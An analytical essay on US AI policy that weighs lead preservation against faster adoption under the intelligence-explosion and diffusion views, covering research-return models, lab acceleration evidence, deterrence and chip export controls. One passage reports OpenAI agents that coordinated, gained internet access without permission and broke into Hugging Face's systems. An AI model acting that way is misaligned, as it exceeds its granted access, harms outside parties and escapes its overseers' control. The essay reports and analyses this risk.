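# Preserving the AI lead or speeding adoption: US policy under two views of advanced AI

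## Two views of how AI gains power, and the policies each suggests

United States policy on artificial intelligence (AI) has two aims that compete for the same money, officials' time and political capital. Lead preservation policies, such as limits on chip exports and tighter security at AI companies, are meant to keep the most advanced American AI ahead of rivals' AI, especially China's, and to stop rivals from obtaining it. Adoption acceleration policies, such as simpler government purchasing and training for workers, are meant to get existing AI into wide and competent use. A government can do some of both, but an official who spends a year negotiating chip restrictions with allies can't use that time to rewrite purchasing rules.

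How the US should divide its effort between preserving its AI lead and speeding adoption depends partly on a forecast. Some analysts expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the AI research and compresses years of progress into months or less. People who hold the explosion view believe this is likely soon and will decide who gains from AI. People who hold the diffusion view think who gains depends on the pace of adoption rather than the pace of invention. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, government and daily work, including the reorganisation needed to benefit from it.

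The best-known statements of the two views appeared two weeks apart in April 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors present a month-by-month scenario of an intelligence explosion. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the diffusion view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

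### Basic concepts

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The weights fit in a file, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagine would be about three terabytes for a leading model in early 2027.

Compute is the hardware and running time that developers use to train and operate AI, measured in arithmetic operations. By the scenario's figures, training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as many. Only a few companies can pay for training on the largest scale. Those with the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Most of them keep their best weights secret and sell access over the internet. Anyone may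 download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take them back afterwards.

Export controls are laws that ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence to export them. In AI, they mostly apply to the specialised chips that supply compute. Government procurement is how agencies buy goods and services, under rules on bidding, contracts and security. Slow procurement delays AI adoption because an agency that cannot buy a system within a reasonable time will be using an old one or none.

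### The explosion view

The idea of an intelligence explosion dates back some sixty years, to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good added, as quoted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, that the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to control it, and that somebody would more likely than not build one within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument does not depend on it. The argument leaves open how much better each generation of machines would be and how long each would take to build,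 which researchers have since tried to estimate by modeling the returns to research effort.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe self-improvement that starts with a less capable machine than Good's. In their scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains its AI to be good at AI research above all and uses each model to build the next. This is called recursive self-improvement, and it is full once it needs no human work. They track it with a multiplier on algorithmic progress, which is progress from better methods rather than more hardware. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 by June and about 50 by September. Superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December.

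The labour of AIs doing AI research therefore drives events in the scenario. In March 2027 OpenBrain has 200,000 copies of a model at work, which the scenario equates with 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without these AIs, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and other steps hold up the work. By September the main bottleneck is compute for running experiments.

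Factories, customers and regulators play little part at this stage. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, notes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the intelligence explosion happens inside a data centre and so avoids most physical bottlenecks, and that superintelligence then arrives in a world that has otherwise not changed.

In the scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. China's leading company gets the model running but still advances at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it is short of compute. The White House responds with stricter chip controls and drastic security measures at OpenBrain, including wiretapping its staff. These events show why the explosion view supports preserving the lead. A rival needs both the weights and the chips to keep up, and both countries expect small differences in AI to become critical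 military ones.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors present this as a forecast, not as advice. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians (the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late) were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's own median for the explosion had already slipped to 2028 by publication, as Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

In its forecast update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. It judged that the scenario had been wrong to predict that China would combine its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already reported that Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI that a lab would keep even if that required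 laying off all its human software engineers.

These grades are respectable for such a specific forecast, but they cover its easier part. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. The explosion comes after that, and the co-authors say they are substantially less certain about that period.

### The diffusion view

The diffusion view grew out of research on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that most industries use but that require complementary changes in each. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the economic historian Paul David's account of electrification. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed in productivity figures. Factory owners saw large gains only after they had redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they organised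 work, hired and trained workers. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has applied this line of research to the rivalry between states.

Electricity and the internet also count as "normal" in the sense of the essay's title, so the word does not mean minor. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Invention produces new AI methods, innovation turns them into products, adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives a software example in which large language models are the invention, a code editor with AI built in is the product, and people who make simple apps with it are the early adopters.

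In this view, the pace of events depends on how fast people and organisations can change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to improve through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better. The cars took longer because each round put lives at risk, so developers could not safely scale up the process as fast. Learning is also slow in many offices. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and privacy rules or caution keep it from sharing the rest, so an AI system may have to learn the work sector by sector or even firm by firm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect transformative economic effects to take decades.

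On this view, the country that uses AI best has the advantage in national power. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize*, a commentary on American strategy, argues that frontier breakthroughs matter only insofar as they change how institutions adopt AI, and that technical capability becomes geopolitical leverage through diffusion.

### Where the two views collide

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that the dispute is about how fast AI will improve. They expect effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. The AI Futures Project's grades are mostly irrelevant for the same reason, since a scenario can be right about the labs while offices and hospitals change at their usual pace. *AI 2027* also includes some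 slow diffusion. In late 2026 of the scenario, the Pentagon wants more of OpenBrain's AI, but its own procurement process slows it down.

The main disagreement is over what happens after recursive self-improvement. Alexander considers recursive self-improvement a central crux. Narayanan and Kapoor gave it little space because they think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI, such as the time a drug trial takes, lie largely outside the system, and a better technical design does not remove them. Alexander partly answers this with his picture of the data centre, because clinical trials and building permits will not stop an intelligence explosion in its early months if it needs nothing from the outside world then. But this does not show that superintelligence would get past those obstacles afterwards, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. They concede that their whole thesis is more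 likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved, though they wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to it. By mid-2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate in the AI Futures Project's update was that AI had doubled the speed of coding at the leading labs, which is far from full automation but no longer negligible.

### Two bundles of policy

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences for building or distributing powerful models, and bans on open-weight models. They reject most such measures but see why someone who expects superintelligence would find them appealing or even necessary, because a government can monitor a handful of developers but not thousands. Their own proposals for spreading the benefits of AI include worker training, open government data and clear legal rules.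 The table groups the main policies by whether they limit access to AI or spread its benefits.

| Instrument | Purpose | View that usually goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Limit a rival's compute, and so its ability to train and run powerful AI | Explosion |
| Security for data centres and model weights | Prevent a rival from copying a model it could not yet build | Explosion |
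| Oversight of frontier labs | Let the government know, and if necessary restrain, what the labs are building | Explosion; many who hold the diffusion view also want disclosure |
| Procurement reform | Let agencies buy and use AI sooner | Diffusion |
| Training and AI literacy | Give workers the skills to use AI well | Diffusion |
| Open government data | Give AI users material they could not reach before | Diffusion |
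| Standards and clear legal rules | Settle what is allowed and who is liable, so that firms dare to adopt | Diffusion |

The last column describes a tendency, with prominent exceptions on both sides. Kokotajlo's group, for example, eventually recommended slowing AI development rather than trying to outrun China. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the means: slower research, more transparency from the labs, and power spread over more companies and countries. Belief in an intelligence explosion can thus lead to support for a deal with China, which gives up some of the US lead, as well as for a race against it.

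On the other side, Kapoor and Narayanan do not object to chip controls as such. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call the controls "a modest intervention" of a kind that countries routinely make to protect a lead in innovation. But they doubt that the controls can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

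Many people hold a mixture of the two views. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its risks are abnormal enough to justify restricting what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor have warned that a middle position easily becomes inconsistent. Thompson's seems consistent. As they point out in their reply to him, an attacker can do harm with AI without first going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Analysts at RAND, a policy research organisation, divide the competition further, into five related races that include building human-level AI first, adopting AI at scale across the economy and managing its risks. A country could lead in one and trail in another. The two camps have looked for common ground, and by September 2025 they were preparing a joint statement.

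Neither view is enough on its own to justify its usual policies. Even if an intelligence explosion is coming, advocates of chip controls still have to show that a lead of some months would matter when it happens, and that the controls would lengthen that lead. Those who want government to speed adoption have to show more than that adoption decides the outcome. They also have to show that purchasing rules and a lack of skills are what holds adoption back, and that a government can do something about them.

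## Why an intelligence explosion would make a lead decisive

The argument for preserving the American lead starts inside AI companies and ends with the balance of power between states. It has five steps:

1. AI that does AI research makes AI progress much faster.
2. Once progress is much faster, a lead of a few months becomes a large lead in capability.
3. A country with far more capable AI can turn it into military, economic or political power.
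4. Rivals cannot cancel the lead by copying or stealing it.
5. The acceleration comes soon enough that today's lead is the one that counts.

The argument depends on every step being true. If each step had an 80% probability, given that the earlier ones were true, the probability that all of them were true would be about 33%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a short version of the argument in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He wrote that a country might turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, but he did not forecast that this would happen.

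### The feedback loop and what slows it

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case that automated research would accelerate progress. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper concentrates on software, meaning better algorithms, data, code and ways of running research. A lab can use a better model in its own research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

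In an intelligence explosion, better AI amounts to a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds better AI. Chan and colleagues estimate how large that workforce could be from the amount of text a lab's computers can generate. OpenAI alone can produce about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which serves as a rough measure of one researcher's working day. Dividing daily output by this figure gives 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. The estimate applies only once models do research at expert level and cost no more to run than today's models.

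Feedback loops are common in technology. Engineers use computers to design better computer chips, for example, and this has not caused an explosion. AI research would differ in the share of the work that the product itself can do. As that share approaches 100%, human labour stops limiting the speed of the loop.

Four frictions work against an intelligence explosion. The first is diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and a larger workforce duplicates more of its effort. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required ever more researchers.

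The second friction is a shortage of compute or data. Labs test ideas by running experiments. If these experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence available suggests that software alone cannot produce an explosion, but it can if small experiments predict well what will work at large scale. Nobody outside the labs knows which is true. The supply of internet text will also grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can get around this by generating their own attempts and learning from which ones succeed. AI research is suited to this method too, since an AI agent can make a change, run a test and look at the result. Biology is less suited to it because experiments there are slow and expensive.

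Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, and the remaining human work would then set the pace. In theoretical models, fast enough automation could overcome this, but no one has measured which tasks those will be. The last friction is that some steps take time that extra labour cannot shorten. A large training run, for example, can take three months or more. Labs can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though it is unclear how far that approach can go.

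### Returns to research effort

The best-studied friction is diminishing returns, and here economists have a model. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour, human or automated. Chan and colleagues write the speed of improvement as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much more progress extra labour brings, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. When AI does all of the research, research labour E rises in proportion to the software level A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which increases over time only if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. If r is below 1, progress slows even with full automation. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is above 1, it accelerates for as long as r stays there.

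Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. From that starting rate, progress becomes ten times as fast after eight or nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

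These 17 months are counted from when AI research is fully automated, not from today. They are also sensitive to r. With β held at 1.01, the time rises to about two and a half years if r is 1.2 and falls to about nine months if r is 1.9. In every case, the software must become many times better for the pace to rise tenfold. With the average values, it must become about 360 times better, and r must stay above 1 throughout.

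Whether r is above 1 is uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade. The historical data come from years in which labs increased compute and research staff together. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to labour may therefore be due to the added compute, which a software-driven explosion would have to do without. If, for illustration, half of the measured return to labour were due to compute, λ would be 0.70 and r about 0.7, and there would be no explosion.

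Other errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which have been large. They also treat a more capable model as equivalent to more researchers, although one brilliant researcher may achieve what any number of mediocre ones cannot. Beyond a certain point the equation fails, because it predicts infinite progress in a finite time. Economists have tested it on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates an intelligence explosion would involve. Physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, and nobody knows how much progress is possible before that. The estimates therefore suggest that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, but they do not show that it is more likely than not.

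### Evidence of acceleration inside the labs

AI already does much of the work of developing AI. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Neither figure measures how much faster the models are improving, since writing code was never the only limit on progress.

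METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before in their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and it found no bottleneck that would soon stop the acceleration.

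The doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%.

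Part of the speed-up may have another cause. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new training method can therefore speed up progress even if people invented it without AI's help. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now.

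Doubling the overall pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that increase from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods in turn require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour productivity must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times to account for the easy ideas that the faster pace has already used up. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

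Cotra's calculation supports the explosion view because it suggests that AI is already a very powerful research tool. It also shows how much frictions limit progress, since on her assumptions research labour became roughly ten times as productive but progress only doubled. The next doubling would take a much larger gain in labour, which has to come from AI because the human workforce grows slowly.

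Cotra's estimate that methods are improving two to three times as fast is close to the multiplier in *AI 2027* for the same period. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, considers METR's finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He adds that some experts had expected far less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone are still consistent with steady progress after a single jump, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

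OpenAI measures how often its AI agents finish research tasks without help. In October 2026, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. One would expect this unevenness if hard-to-automate tasks are going to be the bottleneck. In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than measures of this kind, because research has many other bottlenecks.

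In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's progress, although AI wrote most of the lab's production code. The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. But seven weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

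These statements conflict less than they seem to. In the interview, recursive self-improvement means any use of AI to help scientists design, train and debug the next model. AI can help a great deal with this work while the lab's rate of progress stays the same, because each new advance requires more work than the last. A lab can also release models more often without improving them faster. The October measurement is better evidence of pace, though the later remark may reflect newer models that the measurement did not cover. The evidence from the three labs supports some acceleration, probably strong at Anthropic, but no one has yet measured anything close to a tenfold pace.

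### How a three-month lag grows

Suppose a Chinese lab is three months behind an American one and both follow the same path. If both progressed ten times as fast as they do now, the Chinese lab would still be three months behind, but the two labs' models would differ as much as models released two and a half years apart do today.

| Pace of progress | Three-month lag | Six-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
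|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| Twice today's | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| Ten times today's | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |

The table gives the gap in years of progress at today's pace, assuming that the faster pace has lasted for the whole lag. In Chan and colleagues' model, the pace is still rising, so the gap grows more gradually. When the leader first reaches ten times today's pace, a follower three months behind is moving at about four times today's pace, and the gap is about 1.5 years of progress.

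In this arithmetic, the follower still reaches each level of capability three months after the leader. Acceleration widens the capability gap, but it does not by itself give the leader more time. If physical limits eventually slow both labs, the follower catches up, because it reaches the same ceiling three months later. Such a lead is decisive only if the leader uses it within those three months to do something the follower cannot undo.

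If the leader has more compute, its lead also grows in time, measured in months or years. The follower has fewer chips to run its automated researchers and their experiments, so it advances more slowly at every stage. But imitating a result is often easier than inventing it, which helps the follower. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the compute gap. The next section covers the measured gaps between American and Chinese AI and the chip rules.

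If the follower steals the leader's current weights, a gap of 2.5 years immediately falls to zero. After that, the gap again depends on compute. If the thief advances at half the leader's pace, as in *AI 2027*, and the leader is at ten times today's pace, a new gap of 1.25 years opens within three months. A single theft therefore helps a rival with little compute only briefly, but it lets a rival with equal compute keep up from then on.

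### From capability to power

Whether a lead is decisive depends on what a country could do with AI a few years ahead of its rivals'. Chan and colleagues think a state might turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They also mention targeted persuasion of important decision-makers. Checks on power, whether between states or within one, work only while no actor can plan and act far better than the others.

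Cyber operations are well suited to a short lead, because an attacker needs software and access to a network, and an AI system can find weaknesses in many networks at once. Most other forms of power take longer to build. A country whose AI designs a better missile or submarine still needs factories, materials and trained crews. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. The diffusion view is strongest here, because it concerns work done outside the data centre. If the leader needs years to turn AI capability into power and its rival is three months behind, the rival will have comparable AI long before the leader finishes.

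The leader might still turn a brief advantage into a lasting one if a cyber operation could stop the rival's progress, for example by disabling its data centres. But this would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state, and models of research returns cannot predict the consequences.

The argument also assumes that the leader controls the AI it has built. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, assigned to separate cybersecurity tests, coordinated and obtained internet access without permission. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An intelligence explosion would leave people less involved in research and less able to notice such behaviour. If the AI pursues goals of its own, a developer with a three-month lead would only lose control sooner than its rivals.

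Control by a company is also different from control by a government. American labs are private and use their best models internally first, so officials may not know how capable those models are. A national lead depends on the government being able to find out what the labs have and lawfully use it.

### Whether rivals can copy the lead

An intelligence explosion driven by software would produce better model weights and more knowledge about how to train them, both of which can be copied. A lead based on them would therefore be much easier to steal than a lead in chip factories.

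Research knowledge may be harder to protect than a model's weights. A thief needs access to a company's computers to copy the weights, but an employee can remember a research idea and a published report can reveal one. Anthropic evidently takes this risk seriously, since it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers. As AI agents do more of the research, fewer employees may know how the newest methods work, which removes one source of leaks, but the agents' records become another target for spies.

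Rivals can also catch up without stealing anything, by discovering the same methods themselves or by building on open-weight models. So it is too strong to assume that nobody can ever copy the lead. But for the argument to work, copying only has to take longer than the leader needs to act, and good security and scarce chips could keep rivals from catching up for some months.

### How near the critical period is

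The timing of an intelligence explosion matters because a lead in AI doesn't last long. If the explosion comes in 2045, we can infer little about who will be ahead when it starts from the state of American and Chinese labs in 2026. Measures that extend the lead by a few months now would mostly be wasted, while slower investments in science, industry and institutions would have two decades to produce results.

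Many insiders expect it much sooner. *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports on the company Gladstone AI's interviews with researchers, most of them from labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. They expected recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues reach a similar date by extrapolating from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, AI will handle research projects of several months by mid-2028. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

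These forecasts refer to different events. Recursive self-improvement has already begun on a loose definition, but the 17-month calculation assumes that AI does all the research. OpenAI's planned researcher would work under human supervision, but if it amounted to full automation in March 2028, the central estimates of r would imply a tenfold pace in about August 2029. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs of this.

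A critical period before 2030 is thus plausible enough to plan for. Some of the usual ways to preserve a lead would then be too slow. A new chip factory that takes four years to build would come too late, but security at existing data centres could still help.

### Whether the explosion view makes adoption pointless

In "The AI Trilemma" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), the journalist and historian Sebastian Mallaby argues that belief in a singularity, a point beyond which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can foresee the result, makes near-term adoption look pointless. On that view, an agency has little reason to spend two years teaching its staff to use a system that will be obsolete before they finish, especially if a superintelligence can later reorganise the agency for them. The same belief makes every month of lead look extremely valuable, so it shifts money and attention from speeding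 adoption to preserving the lead.

Mallaby argues against the belief, and the evidence above gives good reasons to doubt it. The estimates of r are consistent with progress fading, limited compute may slow research, and a superintelligent system would still have to wait for experiments and supply chains. For someone who puts the chance of an explosion before 2030 at 30%, adoption still has its ordinary value in the other 70% of cases.

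Even someone who firmly expects an intelligence explosion has reasons to want adoption. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments learn to integrate AI safely into their work before an explosion starts, because normal policymaking would be too slow to respond afterward. An official who has never used AI agents would find it hard to judge what they are doing in a lab. Expecting an explosion therefore strengthens the case for quick adoption in the parts of government that would have to manage the crisis, though it weakens the case for slow projects whose benefits are ten years away.

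### Deterrence, slowdown and pacing

Someone can also accept all five steps without favouring a race. If a small lead can become decisive, China has the same reason to fear an American intelligence explosion as the US has to fear a Chinese one. Because of this fear, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state will sabotage any rival project that threatens to give one country dominance, first through covert cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and want governments to make it stable. They also propose keeping dangerous AI and chips from terrorists and investing in domestic chip production.

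In this strategy, trying to extend a lead without limit is dangerous because a lead large enough to be decisive is also large enough to provoke an attack. But a state can't deter research it doesn't detect, and research by AI agents inside a data centre leaves few outward signs. Chan and colleagues warn that a lab could automate much of its research without any outsider knowing. If research ran at ten times today's pace, a rival that took three months to notice would have missed the equivalent of 2.5 years of progress at today's pace.

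The agreed slowdown in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project calls "Plan A", relies on verification where the deterrence strategy relies on the threat of sabotage. Each side must be able to check that the other is keeping to the agreed pace, because a hidden project that ran at full speed for a few months could gain an overwhelming advantage. As automated research gets faster, cheating brings a larger advantage and inspectors have less time to catch it. The race argument is therefore also a reason to start work on verification early, since an agreement will be hardest to reach once one side is about to pull away.

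Amodei proposes a middle course between a race and a treaty. In an essay of 12 September 2026 he urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", so that safety measures could catch up. He wanted outside evaluators embedded in the leading labs, an idea that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported. Amodei also favours tighter controls on China's access to advanced AI. These proposals are compatible if labs use their lead for safety work. A lab that is six months ahead can use three of those months for testing and remain in front, and chip controls that lengthen the lead leave more time for testing.

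His proposal depends on restraint by companies that compete with one another, and METR's assessment shows how hard that is. METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in the same months that its chief executive called for a slower pace. OpenAI has written that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, but it is working towards an automated researcher. The size of the lead also limits how long American labs can pause. If China is three months behind, a three-month pause would let it draw level, unless the controls slow Chinese labs by more than the pause slows American ones.

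## Export controls on chips, cloud computing and models

The US government's main tool for slowing Chinese labs is the export licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need one and who gets it. BIS has no power over how a Chinese company trains its models, so its refusals matter only if they lead, through several steps, to fewer or weaker models.

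### From a refused licence to a weaker model

BIS controls AI chips by performance. Its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies the operations a chip can do per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A company that wants to export a chip above the limit must apply for a licence. Officials review the application either case by case or under a presumption of denial, which means they refuse it unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. The rules also cover many chips that never pass through the US. Nvidia, the leading designer, has its chips made in Taiwan, but BIS claims jurisdiction over them because the factories use American technology.

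The licence system is meant to reduce the number of advanced chips Chinese buyers get, but it does little if officials hesitate to enforce it. Smugglers get around the system by having a company in a third country buy chips legally and pass them on. In a related case, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, came under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American AI compute. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, cites reports that Commerce paused the investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List only on 23 November 2026. The list names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

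Restricting chip exports should leave Chinese developers with less compute, but until November 2026 a gap in the rules let them rent time in a Malaysian data centre full of American chips and send the finished weights home over the internet. China also makes its own chips, such as Huawei's Ascend range, and the US restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to keep them inferior. Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, puts Chinese chips one or two generations behind the most advanced Western ones in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He criticises the controls but accepts that they have limited Chinese chipmakers in the near term.

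Less compute should in turn slow progress, though efficiency gains soften the effect. With training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, a lab with one-seventh of a rival's compute needs about 13 months, or just under three doublings, to match the rival's current model. American labs benefit from the same gains, so a lab with fewer chips still lags behind them. A compute shortage also limits how many copies of a finished model a lab can run.

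Finally, a rival can copy a model's behaviour without its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a trained model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese labs such as DeepSeek of doing this, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. Graylin answers that most labs distil one another's models, and that copying cannot explain most Chinese advances when China publishes over 40% of the world's AI papers. They may both be right, since distillation can save a follower much of the cost of a discovery even if the follower has plenty of good researchers. Chip controls do nothing to prevent distillation, and a thief who stole a model's weights would bypass the controls on chips, cloud computing and models altogether.

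### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the present system of controls on 7 October 2022 with a rule on advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS gave a military reason for the rule. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's summary, quotes BIS on China's rapidly developing supercomputers and on the need to restrict its access to high-end chips with military uses. Two more rules reinforced the first in October 2023. The case for these controls did not depend on an intelligence explosion, but people who hold that view later gave the existing controls a second purpose.

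In its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend the system to the whole world through its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025. Here "diffusion" meant the spread of chips and models between countries, not the adoption that the diffusion view is about. The framework required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, for the weights of the most advanced closed models (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, 2025). It exempted 18 allies and capped exports to about 120 other countries (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*).

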